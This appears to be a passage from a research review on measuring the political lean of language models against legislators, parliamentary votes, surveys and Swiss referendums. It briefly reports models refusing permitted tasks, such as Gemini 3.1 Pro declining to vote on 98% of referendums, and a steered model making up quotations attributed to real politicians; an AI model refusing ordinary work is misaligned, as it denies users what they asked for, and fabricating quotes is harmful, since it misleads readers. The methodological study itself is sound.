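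According to DW-NOMINATE, the 44 Republicans who sat in the House throughout those years moved right, from an average of 0.54 to 0.64. The questionnaires show almost no such movement. In 698 comparisons of the same candidate's answers in two election years, the average change was 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was close to zero within each party. The parties still moved apart, because new members replaced old ones. Republicans who entered the House averaged 0.45 on the questionnaire, compared with 0.34 for those who left. The equivalent change among Democrats was smaller and not statistically significant.

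Moskowitz and colleagues calculated how often departing and new legislators in each party chose the more conservative answer. On cultural issues such as abortion and drugs, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 24 percentage points among departing legislators and 41 points among new ones. On economic issues, the gap did not change significantly. A Congress that voted more often on abortion and less often on the budget would therefore have looked more polarised even with the same members.

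Only about 28% of the members who served in those years had answered the questionnaire at least twice, and they chose to take part. Their voting records polarised at the same rate as everyone else's, which is reassuring, but people who fill in questionnaires may still be unusually consistent. A fixed set of questions also misses any new issue that divides the parties.

A question's meaning can also change when its wording doesn't. In the three elections up to 2000, 22% of candidates wanted to raise taxes on high incomes, compared with 41% in the three elections after the large tax cut of 2001. Some candidates had changed their answers, perhaps because the same words now meant reversing a recent cut. Moskowitz and colleagues found that candidates' overall positions were stable, but answers to single questions can still change considerably.

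### Agendas and party discipline

A legislature's leaders largely decide what it votes on. A majority party can schedule a bill to embarrass its opponents, or avoid a vote on one that would split its own members. Moskowitz and colleagues cite an estimate by the political scientist Frances Lee that changes in the agenda account for more than a third of the growth in Senate polarisation between 1981 and 2004. The mix of subjects also varies between Congresses. Budgets and economic regulation made up 35% of votes in 2005–06 and 62% in 2011–12. A language model that is left-wing on economics and moderate on everything else would look further left on the later set of votes.

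Party discipline affects how legislators vote. In many parliaments the opposition votes as a bloc against the government's proposals, even those that would move policy in the direction the opposition prefers. Bateman and Lapinski note that the main dimension in such votes separates government from opposition and may not run from left to right. A language model isn't subject to party discipline, so if it votes for a government bill that the opposition rejected for tactical reasons, it is placed closer to the government even if it doesn't share the government's ideology.

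Even in the United States, where party discipline is weaker, a single scale fits loyal party members best. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, found that one dimension correctly fitted 98% of votes in the House of 2009–10, but only 80% of those cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed both government spending and foreign wars. The scale made Paul look more moderate than most Republicans, although he held firm views that no party combined. Gerrish and Blei improved the fit by letting each member's position vary with the subject of the bill. Language models don't take their opinions from a party either, so a moderate score may hide a similar mix of firm views.

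### Motions from three parliaments

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* is the largest test of language models on parliamentary votes, with benchmarks for the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The researchers collected the motions automatically and took every Dutch motion from a fixed period, so they could not pick convenient ones. Politicians still influenced the choice of questions, since they decided which motions to propose.

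The models received only the part of each motion that calls for action, because the preamble usually argues for that action. The prompt told them to "Vote for or against the following motion" and to reply in one word. In the Spanish test, models could also abstain, as members of the Spanish parliament can. All the models ran at the setting that makes their answers most repeatable.

The researchers used partial least squares regression to turn votes into positions on the economic and GAL-TAN scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. This method finds combinations of votes that rise and fall with the parties' expert ratings. Principal component analysis would instead have found the biggest division in the votes, which in a parliament might have been the one between government and opposition. To check the method, the researchers left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its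 votes. The predictions accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings.

| | Netherlands | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions | 2,701 | 10,584 | 2,480 |
| Years | 2022–24 | 2018–24 | 2016–25 |
| Parties | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Models agreed most with | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Left-wing parties |
| Models agreed least with | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy | Conservatives, Progress Party | People's Party, Vox |

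In the Netherlands, the models scored between about 4 and 6 on the economic scale, where 0 is furthest left and 10 furthest right, and about 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN, close to the Christian democrats. In Norway, they were further left and closer to the GAL end, near Labour and the parties to its left. In Spain, they were slightly further right on economics than in the other two countries, and closest to the governing Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties. A Norwegian and a Spanish model, each built for its own language, followed the same pattern as the other models.

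The paper describes the models' cultural views as liberal and progressive, but the Dutch scores do not fit. The progressive Dutch parties are at 1 or 2 on GAL-TAN, about four points away from the models. Inconsistent voting may explain part of this gap. If a model's votes have little to do with ideology, the regression tends to put it near the average party, just as random answers to the Political Compass average out at zero.

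A tendency to say "for" could also distort the results. A model that supported every motion would agree 70% of the time with a party that supports 70% of them, and less often with parties that support fewer. Opposition parties often back each other's motions while governing parties vote them down. The four Dutch parties with the highest agreement were all in opposition throughout the period, and so were the top three Norwegian parties. This can't be the whole explanation, because Forum for Democracy was also in opposition and had some of the lowest agreement. Running the same regression on two imaginary voters, one who always votes "for" and one who flips a coin, would show how much of the lean these habits can produce.

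The researchers also tested whether it matters who proposes a motion. They presented each one again under the name of every party in turn and calculated

effect of a party's name = share of motions supported with the name − share supported without it

Here the baseline is the model's own answer to the same motion with no party named, so it does not depend on experts or voters. Naming a right-wing party generally lowered support, and most models showed this for parties such as the Dutch Party for Freedom and Spain's Vox. The effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Naming a left-wing party had smaller, less consistent effects. Some models were exceptions, including Llama 2, which became more willing to support motions from almost any Spanish party. The GPT-4o mini finding is good evidence of unequal treatment, because only the party name changes, but it does not show whether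 the answer with or without the name was better.

The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and the rest were open models with at most 9 billion parameters. They are several generations behind today's models, so the benchmark's method is now more useful than its results.

The parties changed during the period as well. In the Netherlands, GreenLeft and Labour merged, and the researchers recorded a zero wherever the two had voted differently. For New Social Contract, a party formed in 2023, they used the earlier votes of its founder, Pieter Omtzigt. The Spanish motions cover nine years, during which the country went from a conservative government to a left-wing one.

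### The words of legislators

Most people ask language models for text, not votes, so some researchers compare that text with what politicians say. Rozado (2025) used speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022 to find the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, the resulting report, was written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Democrats said "gun violence" and "minimum wage" far more often than Republicans did, while Republicans preferred "illegal immigrants" and "job creators".

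Rozado then had 20 chat models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and counted the phrases. The measure is

score = distance from Democrats' phrase use − distance from Republicans' phrase use

and a negative score means that the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sources use the phrases in identical proportions. All 20 models had negative scores. Base models did too, but they were much closer to zero.

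As a check, Rozado applied the measure to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with bias ratings of the outlets by the media-rating company AllSides. This is good evidence that the measure orders texts roughly correctly from left to right, but not that zero is in the right place. Rozado had also trained one model on right-leaning text and another on left-leaning text. The left-leaning model used far more Democratic phrases, while the right-leaning one used only slightly more Republican phrases. Rozado suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, an ordinary writer with no political lean would get a negative score, and part of the chat models' apparent lean would come from the choice of zero.

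Phrases are also an imperfect guide to opinions. An essay against raising the minimum wage has to mention the minimum wage. And party vocabulary changes with events, so a list from 2010–22 will gradually stop matching how the parties talk.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for partisanship inside a model instead of in its output, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023. When asked to name the party of each tweet's author, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was right 64.4% of the time. Many of the tweets, such as holiday greetings, have no political content.

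Tam then examined the model's internal state as it processed each tweet. The model has 32 layers, and each represents the text as 4,096 numbers. Tam predicted the author's party from these numbers with a logistic equation much like the one for roll-call votes, which gives each number a weight. The weights define a direction, and the further a tweet lies along it, the more Republican it looks. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet lies further along than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The model's internal state contains much more information about party than its direct answers suggest.

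Pushing the model's internal state along this direction changed what it wrote. When it was pushed one way, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and in the other direction it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model also made up quotations and attributed them to real politicians on the matching side.

Removing the partisan component did not reliably produce a neutral model that could serve as a baseline. With the component gone, the model described Bernie Sanders in plain biographical terms, but it still called Medicare for All a step backwards for patients and the repeal of Obamacare a public health crisis. Tam concludes that removal weakens partisan content without guaranteeing neutrality. The direction separates the tweets of two parties in one period, so some of what it captures may be temporary. One of its strongest components responds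 to attacks on the administration, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Under a Republican president, the same kind of complaint would more often come from Democrats.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict what different parties write and say. If a model assigns a text of L word fragments the probability P, its perplexity is

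perplexity = (1/P)^(1/L)

If a model gives a text of four fragments a probability of 1 in 160,000, the text has a perplexity of 20, which is equivalent to choosing each fragment from 20 equally likely options. Lerner and Yvon tested five base models and a post-trained version of each on manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, in 37 languages altogether. They matched the lengths of the parties' texts for the manifestos and national debates, because longer texts are easier to predict.

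Five families of parties were ranked from 0 (worst predicted) to 4 (best), using manifestos in ten languages. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. But the averages did not rise or fall steadily from left to right, since conservatives ranked above both liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. In the European Parliament, the large centre-left and centre-right groups were the easiest to predict, and the Greens were among the hardest. A small Eurosceptic group on the right was nearly as easy to predict as the two large groups.

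Post-training hardly changed these rankings, whereas it moved answers to political questionnaires to the left in several of the studies described earlier. These results are compatible because perplexity measures familiarity rather than agreement. A model can predict a party's speeches well while giving questionnaire answers that oppose its policies. Familiarity still matters to users, because the models also tended to produce worse translations of speeches that they predicted less well. But expecting a fair model to predict all parties equally well assumes that the parties' prose is equally predictable. As Lerner and Yvon acknowledge, some of the texts may also have been in the training data. A party whose manifesto is on more websites would then have an advantage unrelated to its politics.

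### Whose views count

Anchoring a scale on legislators treats the range of their views as the range of legitimate opinion. This is partly justified because voters choose legislators and can remove them, unlike academics or AI companies. But the range depends on who could vote and stand for office. No woman sat in the Congress of 1877, and the white politicians who regained power in the South soon drove nearly all Black members out. A baseline from that Congress would reflect those exclusions.

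Electoral rules also exclude people today. In Germany's 2025 election, more than 9% of voters chose the BSW or the FDP, but each party fell short of the 5% of votes normally needed to enter parliament. Both parties appear in the Wahl-O-Mat, but a baseline made from votes in the new Bundestag would include neither. In the United States, where almost every legislator is a Democrat or a Republican, a model that gives consistently libertarian answers would not be close to either party.

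A researcher also has to decide how much weight to give each party. Suppose three parties are at 2, 5 and 9 on a ten-point left-right scale and hold 50, 40 and 10 seats. The average position is 5.3 if parties count equally, but 3.9 if they are weighted by seats. A model at 4.5 is to the left of the first average and to the right of the second. Counting parties equally gives small parties more weight than their share of support. Weighting by seats gives the governing side more weight, so a change of government can move the baseline even when every party keeps its policies.

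Finally, a model may have memorised the real vote. Parliaments publish their records, and the training text may include a motion along with its sponsor and result. A model that had memorised a motion from Vox could vote against it because of the sponsor, even if the researcher had removed the name. Memorisation can't explain all the results, since the training data for GPT-3.5 ended in 2021, before any of the Dutch votes. For newer models, researchers could compare motions from before and after the end of the training data. They would need to choose the periods carefully, because the Norwegian and Spanish governments both changed hands during the years the benchmarks cover, which also changed the kinds of motion each side proposed.

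## Do different anchors give the same model the same position?

If surveys and recorded votes measure the same political lean, a model that is far left on one should be far left on the other. Psychologists call this agreement between methods convergent validity. Two recent studies tested the same language models against more than one anchor, and the results diverged in both.

Two scales can give different numbers for the same position. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers show different readings in the same room, but both show which of two rooms is warmer. Two political scales can likewise differ only in their zero point and the size of their units, as can two experts' ratings of the same parties.

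A model could then be labeled left-wing on one scale and centrist on the other, but the order of the models stays the same as long as the stretch is positive. If only the labels change, the baseline may fully explain the difference. If the order changes too, either the scales measure different things or at least one of them is noisy.

### Congress, the Supreme Court and the voters

Aldahoul and colleagues put bills, court cases and survey questions to 43 models. The bills came from 1,221 floor votes since January 2007, in which 1,327 members of Congress took part. They left out procedural votes because a model would need too much context to understand them. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House and answer "Yay", "Nay" or "Abstain". For the court cases, the model played a Supreme Court justice and chose a side in 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. For the survey, it played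 a voter and answered the same 46 policy questions as 60,000 Americans.

| Anchor | Where the models fall | Models furthest right | Models furthest left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Between the two parties | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B |
| Supreme Court justices | Left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B |
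| Survey respondents | On the Democratic side | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B |

Different baselines could explain the second column. Members of Congress are further apart politically than ordinary voters, so a model can be well to the left of the public and still fall between the parties in Congress.

The last two columns are harder to explain. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey. Its survey position is unreliable, because it gave usable answers to at most 19% of the questions when the researchers reworded the survey prompt. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE is a better example of a model whose position differs between the two measures. It is among the most liberal on bills and among the most conservative on the survey, and it gave usable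 answers to 89% of the questions under the same rewordings.

Bills and court cases agree better with each other. GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B are furthest right on both, and Llama 3.2 1B and Calme 3.3 3B are furthest left. But this agreement could come from a flaw the two tests share. Most of the models at the left end are small, and their positions may reflect how they answer more than their politics. When the researchers shuffled the answer options on bills, Llama 3.2 1B's votes agreed with its earlier ones no better than chance. In a simpler analysis, they counted how often each model voted with each party in the 2023–24 Congress, and by that measure Llama 3.2 was one of the two most Republican models.

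Aldahoul and colleagues estimated the scale for the justices from justices and models together, and 40 of the 56 voters were models. Its main dimension may therefore partly separate models from people, which would help explain why all the models are on the same side of Roberts and Kennedy. The survey included 41 models among 60,000 people, so the models could hardly affect its scale. The justices' scale also puts Neil Gorsuch closer to the centre than Roberts, although most observers of the Court consider Gorsuch more conservative.

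The congressional analysis also produced a second dimension, which Aldahoul and colleagues interpret as civil rights and social justice. They describe most models as more liberal on it than the typical Democrat, but they also say that its positive end is conservative and place most models "well above the Republican distribution". These statements conflict, and a reversed sign may be the cause, because the direction of such a scale is arbitrary. Until the researchers resolve this, the result can't support a claim about models' views on civil rights. The civil rights label is also doubtful, because NOMINATE's second dimension reflected race mainly in the mid-twentieth century and accounts for little of today's voting.

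### Averages that hide opposed positions

Aldahoul and colleagues also gave each model a separate score on each of eight groups of survey questions. On their scale, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The last row below is the plain average of the eight scores.

| Issue (2022 survey) | Median voter | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
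| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.13 | −0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 0.37 | −0.65 | −0.26 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.45 | −0.52 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.22 |

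Averaged across issues, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Phi 3.5 MoE are both almost exactly at the median voter's position. But Phi is to the right of strong Republicans on guns and police and far to the left of strong Democrats on climate, so someone who asked it only about climate policy would have no reason to call it moderate. GPT-4o's average describes it well because it is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue.

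About half of the issue scores were further left than the average strong Democrat, and only 3% were further right than the average strong Republican. The leftward lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models scored between the two groups.

Scoring "further left than the average strong Democrat" on healthcare is less extreme than it sounds. The score depends on four questions, and 32 of the 39 models scored exactly −0.21, presumably because they gave the liberal answer to all four. Suppose strong Democrats give the liberal answer to each question 90% of the time (an invented figure), independently of their other answers. Then 66% of them would give all four liberal answers. A model that did the same would score to the left of the average strong Democrat, even though most strong Democrats would give the same answers.

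Scores based on so few questions also change easily. On abortion, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores 0.70 on the 2022 survey, well to the right of the median voter, but −0.21 on the 2024 edition. The model was the same both times, so most of the difference must come from the questions or from the respondents who set the scale.

To measure how mixed a model's answers are, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1 and calculated the variance. If p is the share of conservative answers, then

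variance = 4p(1 − p)

which is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they are evenly split. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 18% conservative answers. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, and the median voter scored 0.79. By this measure, the models are about as consistent as strong partisans.

The variance depends only on p, so it cannot distinguish a person whose strong opinions cancel out from one with mild opinions who supports the more modest proposals of each side. Political scientists disagree about which kind of moderate is more common among voters. Scores for separate issues are therefore better evidence of opposed positions than the variance is.

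A similar pattern appeared in ordinary conversation. The researchers took political questions that Americans had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other language models classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a net liberal lean of 7 percentage points, close to the 6 points for the original ChatGPT answers. But 81% of the ChatGPT answers were classified as neutral, compared with only 66% of Grok's. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice.

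The other four models leaned liberal by 12 to 24 points. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the most conservative models on the survey, ranked in the middle of the five. The judges agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38), and the baseline was their own idea of neutrality, so small differences between models mean little.

### Before and after post-training

Aldahoul and colleagues also gave the survey questions to three models before and after post-training. Two of the base models, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, were near the centre. The third, Llama 3.1 70B, was already on the Democratic side on the 2022 questions. After post-training, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen moved furthest, by 3.4 points, and Llama moved by 1 point, on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart.

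Random answers can look centrist, so the researchers checked for them by reversing the order of the options. Three base models mostly kept their answers. The researchers excluded a fourth, Mistral Nemo, because it always picked the first option. Even stable answers may not reflect political views, however. The base version of Qwen gave 46% conservative answers, but a model that supported most proposals regardless of their content could produce a similar split. The results are good evidence that post-training creates a consistent liberal pattern on surveys, but they don't show whether the base models had a political position before post-training.

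The researchers also varied the prompt by rewording the instruction to act as a voter, dropping the role entirely, or telling the model to answer "as an LLM". Among the 33 models that took a position on at least half the questions under every wording, agreement with the original answers averaged a kappa of 0.77 for the rewordings, 0.72 without the role and 0.62 for answers "as an LLM". For a model that supports half of the proposals, a kappa of 0.7 means about 15% of its answers changed. The positions are fairly stable, but the paper overstates this by calling them "essentially invariant" to the verb in the prompt.

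The other ten models stopped taking positions under at least one wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave no usable answers without the role. The role may therefore matter most for the models that the summary leaves out. These checks covered only the survey, so they can't show whether the results for bills and court cases depend on the role.

In a separate experiment that indirectly tests the survey scores, 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with models chosen for their especially liberal or conservative survey answers on the topic. When the models were not told to argue for a side, half of the conversations ended on the side that the models' survey answers implied, and participants' opinions did not measurably shift. When the models were told to argue, 60% of the conversations ended on the assigned side, and the persuasive effect was 10.6 percentage points larger. The 50% result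 suggests that survey scores are a poor guide to how an ordinary conversation will end, although participants' own opinions may also have influenced the outcome.

### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year, and the parties publish recommendations. Joel Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* uses this system to compare a questionnaire with real decisions. Barmettler gave 66 models the 2023 questionnaire from Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Nine leading models then voted on 48 referendums held from March 2021 to March 2026. The main comparison used short official summaries in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums, which left eight models.

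On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, most models agreed most with The Centre or the centre-right FDP. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed most with the centrist Green Liberals on both tests.

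Barmettler summarised each model's pattern with Spearman's rank correlation between the parties' order from left to right and the model's agreement with them. It is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right and +1 if it rises with every step. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and the correlation rose for all eight models. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, the chance that all eight would move in the same direction would be

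2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.8%

This makes an accident unlikely for these 48 referendums. But all eight models voted on the same proposals, so a different set of referendums could have shifted all their positions in another direction.

Questionnaire positions also failed to predict which models would vote further left. The correlation between a model's questionnaire position and its relative agreement with the Social Democrats and the People's Party was −0.25. With only eight models, that is compatible with anything from a strong negative link to a moderate positive one. There was also little variation to predict from, because all 66 models were less spread out on the questionnaire's main left–right dimension than the members of most single parties.

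Two models voted against most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Grok 4.20 supported 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral Large supported 8. Barmettler classified 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. A test that reported only how often the models agreed with each party would make this general tendency to vote no look like a political position.

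Members of the Swiss parliament voted in line with their pre-election statements about 85% of the time, according to *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2010). *The Strength of Promissory Representation* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2009), a working paper from the same project, explains that the comparison used 34 Smartvote questions that later came up in parliament. The questionnaire therefore predicts politicians' concrete votes well, at least on the same subjects. This is an imperfect comparison for language models, because politicians have promises to keep and Barmettler's two tests covered different subjects. A fairer comparison would use only referendums that match a Smartvote question.

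### Why the anchors disagree

Barmettler thinks the most useful explanation is that models support progressive principles but become cautious about concrete proposals with costs. The two tests don't seem to differ in that way. One Smartvote question is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is as concrete as many referendum proposals. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, while the short referendum summaries did not.

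If the explanation is right, models should also show a similar shift to the right in other countries whenever a test uses concrete proposals. Evidence from other parliaments doesn't fit this prediction well. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, the models voted on real motions and still agreed most with left-wing parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Perhaps those motions rarely mentioned costs, but that would need checking.

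A general preference for the status quo explains the results for Grok and Mistral better than those for the other six models. A model that always votes no will look less left-wing if left-wing parties recommend yes more often than other parties do. But the other six models voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals, and their agreement also moved away from the left.

The choice of proposals may matter more. Parliament's own laws usually reach a referendum after the parties have negotiated a compromise that tends to include the centrist ones. Popular initiatives often come from groups that failed to persuade parliament. A slightly left-of-centre voter who judged each proposal on its merits might well side with The Centre more often than with the Social Democrats. The American results raise the same issue, because survey researchers choose questions that ordinary people can understand, whereas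 a bill's description may give few clues about which party supports it. On court cases, the models were almost as likely to side with the usual position of Republican-appointed judges as with that of Democratic-appointed ones, and such mixed votes pull a model towards the middle of the scale.

The models could also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorization can't explain the shift towards the centre, since a referendum's result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But centrist parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated memorized results would agree most with them. Barmettler tested for memorization by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. The two models with enough later votes matched the result somewhat less often in those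 votes: 75% instead of 80% for Cohere's Command A, and 62.5% instead of 75% for Llama 4 Maverick. With only eight later votes per model, the test could detect only a very large effect, and GPT-5.4 was too new for a useful comparison. Calculating how often each party's recommendation matched the result would show what pattern perfect memorization would produce.

Memorization might affect the results for the American court cases too. The conservative side has won most ideologically divided cases since 2006, so a model that had memorized the rulings would score further right. That would fit the finding that larger models, which usually memorize more, came out closer to the conservative justices than small ones did.

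The change of answer format complicates the Swiss comparison. Smartvote's four options are worth 0, 25, 75 and 100 points, and agreement falls with the square of the difference. A model that answers "rather yes" and a politician who answers "rather no" are 50 points apart, so they still agree by

1 − (50/100)² = 75%

In a referendum, the same two would vote on opposite sides, and their agreement would be 0%. The size of the drop in agreement therefore means little. Barmettler argues that converting four options to two could not by itself reverse the order of the parties, but accepts that the study can't fully separate the effect of the format from a real change. The anchor also changed, from individual members' answers to parties' official recommendations.

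The American study gave the models a different role for each anchor. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, earlier research found that a persona's demographic details can significantly change a model's measured position. A model playing a legislator may also imitate legislators' compromises. Researchers could test for this by having every model answer the survey questions as a legislator and consider the bills as a voter. If the results followed the role, the apparent disagreement between anchors would be an effect of how the models were prompted.

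Even with a flawless method, agreement with a policy and a vote on a bill may also be different things. In 1967, Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril reported that many Americans favoured limited government in general but supported most of the particular programmes it paid for. A single left–right position would describe these people badly, and neither view is more genuine than the other.

Noise alone can weaken the match between two tests. If reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that does not come from random error, then

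observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 (again invented), the observed correlation is 0.57. Small differences between models also lower the observed correlation. Measures of American candidates based on votes, donations and surveys correlate strongly across the two parties, but only modestly within each party, where the candidates are more alike. Most language models are as close together as members of one party, so even good tests might rank them differently.

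### What a single score can mean

When two tests have convergent validity, a researcher can combine their scores to get a less noisy estimate of what both tests measure. Without convergent validity, the combined score has no clear meaning. For example, if a model is left-wing on a survey and centrist on referendums, a moderately left-wing average doesn't describe its behaviour on either test.

A published score that doesn't name its anchor is also easy to exploit. A defender of GPT 5.4 could correctly say that it is among the most conservative models on congressional bills, and a critic could reply, also correctly, that it is further left than the average strong Democrat on healthcare and government spending. A developer who tested a model against several anchors could publish only the result that made the model look most neutral.

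Rankings have the same weakness. A ranking may be valid for one test but fail to predict the order of the models on another. If a government compared models by their survey scores, it could not assume that the more centrist one would also summarise bills more neutrally. It would need to test the models on tasks similar to the ones it planned to use them for.

Debevc and colleagues recommend reporting a model's position under a stated test design and how far that position moves when the design changes. A developer could use the same format for anchors, publishing one position for each anchor along with the scores for separate issues, the share of refusals, and the result for an imaginary model that always says no. Readers could treat the lean as general if the positions agreed, and otherwise use the result for the anchor closest to their purpose.

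## Does a model's lean carry over to another country or language?

Most tests of political bias in language models come from the United States or western Europe, but people use the same models all over the world. A lean measured in one country may not carry over to another because the political centre is different there. People there may also hold different combinations of opinions, and the model may answer differently in the local language.

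### Economic and cultural opinions

Americans with conservative cultural views also tend to favour free markets. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) finds that this pattern is uncommon across 99 countries, using World Values Survey data. It compares three cultural attitudes (to sexual morality, immigration and women's role at work) with two economic ones (to welfare and private ownership of business). Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural views went with right-wing economic views in 7–21% of countries and with left-wing economic views in 34–58%. The remaining countries showed no clear relationship.

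Malka and colleagues describe the more common pattern as protection versus freedom. Some people want the state to protect both traditional norms and their standard of living, while others want less interference in both. This pattern is especially common in formerly communist countries. Cultural conservatism and support for free markets go together mainly among people who follow politics closely in developed, socially liberal countries, which suggests that these people learn the combination from politicians and the media. But the correlations are weak, and the newest survey data are from 2010–14.

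This matters for any test that places a model on a population's main line of disagreement. Suppose researchers measure economic and cultural views in two hypothetical countries, using standard deviations from each national average, with higher numbers further right. In country A, people who are further right on economics also tend to be further right on culture, while in country B they tend to be further left on culture.

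position in A = 0.7 × economic + 0.7 × cultural

position in B = 0.7 × economic − 0.7 × cultural

A model that is one standard deviation left of average on both economic and cultural questions scores −1.4 on the main scale in country A, which is well to the left, and 0 in country B, which is exactly average. Its answers are equally far from average opinion in both countries, but B's main scale runs from protection to freedom, so the model's economic and cultural leanings cancel out. Separate economic and cultural scores would show its left lean in both countries.

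Party labels are also hard to translate. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) had models play supporters of Argentine political traditions and had to explain the names to foreign readers. In Argentina, a "radical" supports the centrist Radical Civic Union, and a "libertarian" supports the movement of President Javier Milei. The researchers describe Peronism as running from the centre-left to left-wing populism, although a Peronist president, Carlos Menem, privatised much of the economy in the 1990s.

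### Health care in the United States and Britain

Suppose a model says that government should make sure everyone has health care. In November 2025, 90% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans agreed that this is the federal government's responsibility, according to Pew Research Center. An American scoring key would therefore count the answer as left-wing.

Britain has had a tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) since 1948. Nuffield Trust's *Public satisfaction with the NHS and social care in 2025* reports that 81% of people wanted taxes to fund the NHS and 74% thought it should be available to everyone. Supporters of different British parties disagree more clearly about how much to spend. In NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 43*, the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning voters on raising taxes and spending was 31 points, up from 12 in 2010.

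| Position (2025) | Left-leaning supporters | Right-leaning supporters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: government is responsible for health coverage for all | Democrats 90% | Republicans 41% | 49 |
| Britain: the NHS should "definitely" be available to everyone | Labour 68% | Conservatives 45% | 23 |
| Britain: the NHS should "definitely" be available to everyone | Labour 68% | Reform UK 30% | 38 |
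| Britain: raise taxes and spending | Labour, Liberal Democrats and Greens 52% | Conservatives and Reform UK 21% | 31 |

If a researcher used the American scoring key in Britain, a model that said health coverage is the government's job would get a left-wing point, even though three quarters of Britons share that view. The meaning of the opposite answer changes even more, because a model that gave it would agree with 59% of Republicans but be outside the mainstream in Britain.

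The figure for Reform UK shows that the issue isn't completely settled in Britain. The British party figures leave out people who answered "probably", so they can't be compared directly with the American ones. Some respondents may also have understood "everyone" to include recent immigrants, which would make the question partly about immigration. Both baselines are also changing. Republican agreement has risen by 9 points since 2021, while British support for universal availability has fallen.

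### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way across groups, languages or years. For a single question, survey researchers often write

answer = starting level + sensitivity × position + error

where the position is the political view that the question is supposed to measure. They distinguish three degrees of invariance:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every group. A combined left-right scale lacks it in a country where economic and cultural views go in opposite directions.
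- Metric invariance means that the sensitivities are also equal, so a one-point difference in position has the same effect on the answers everywhere.
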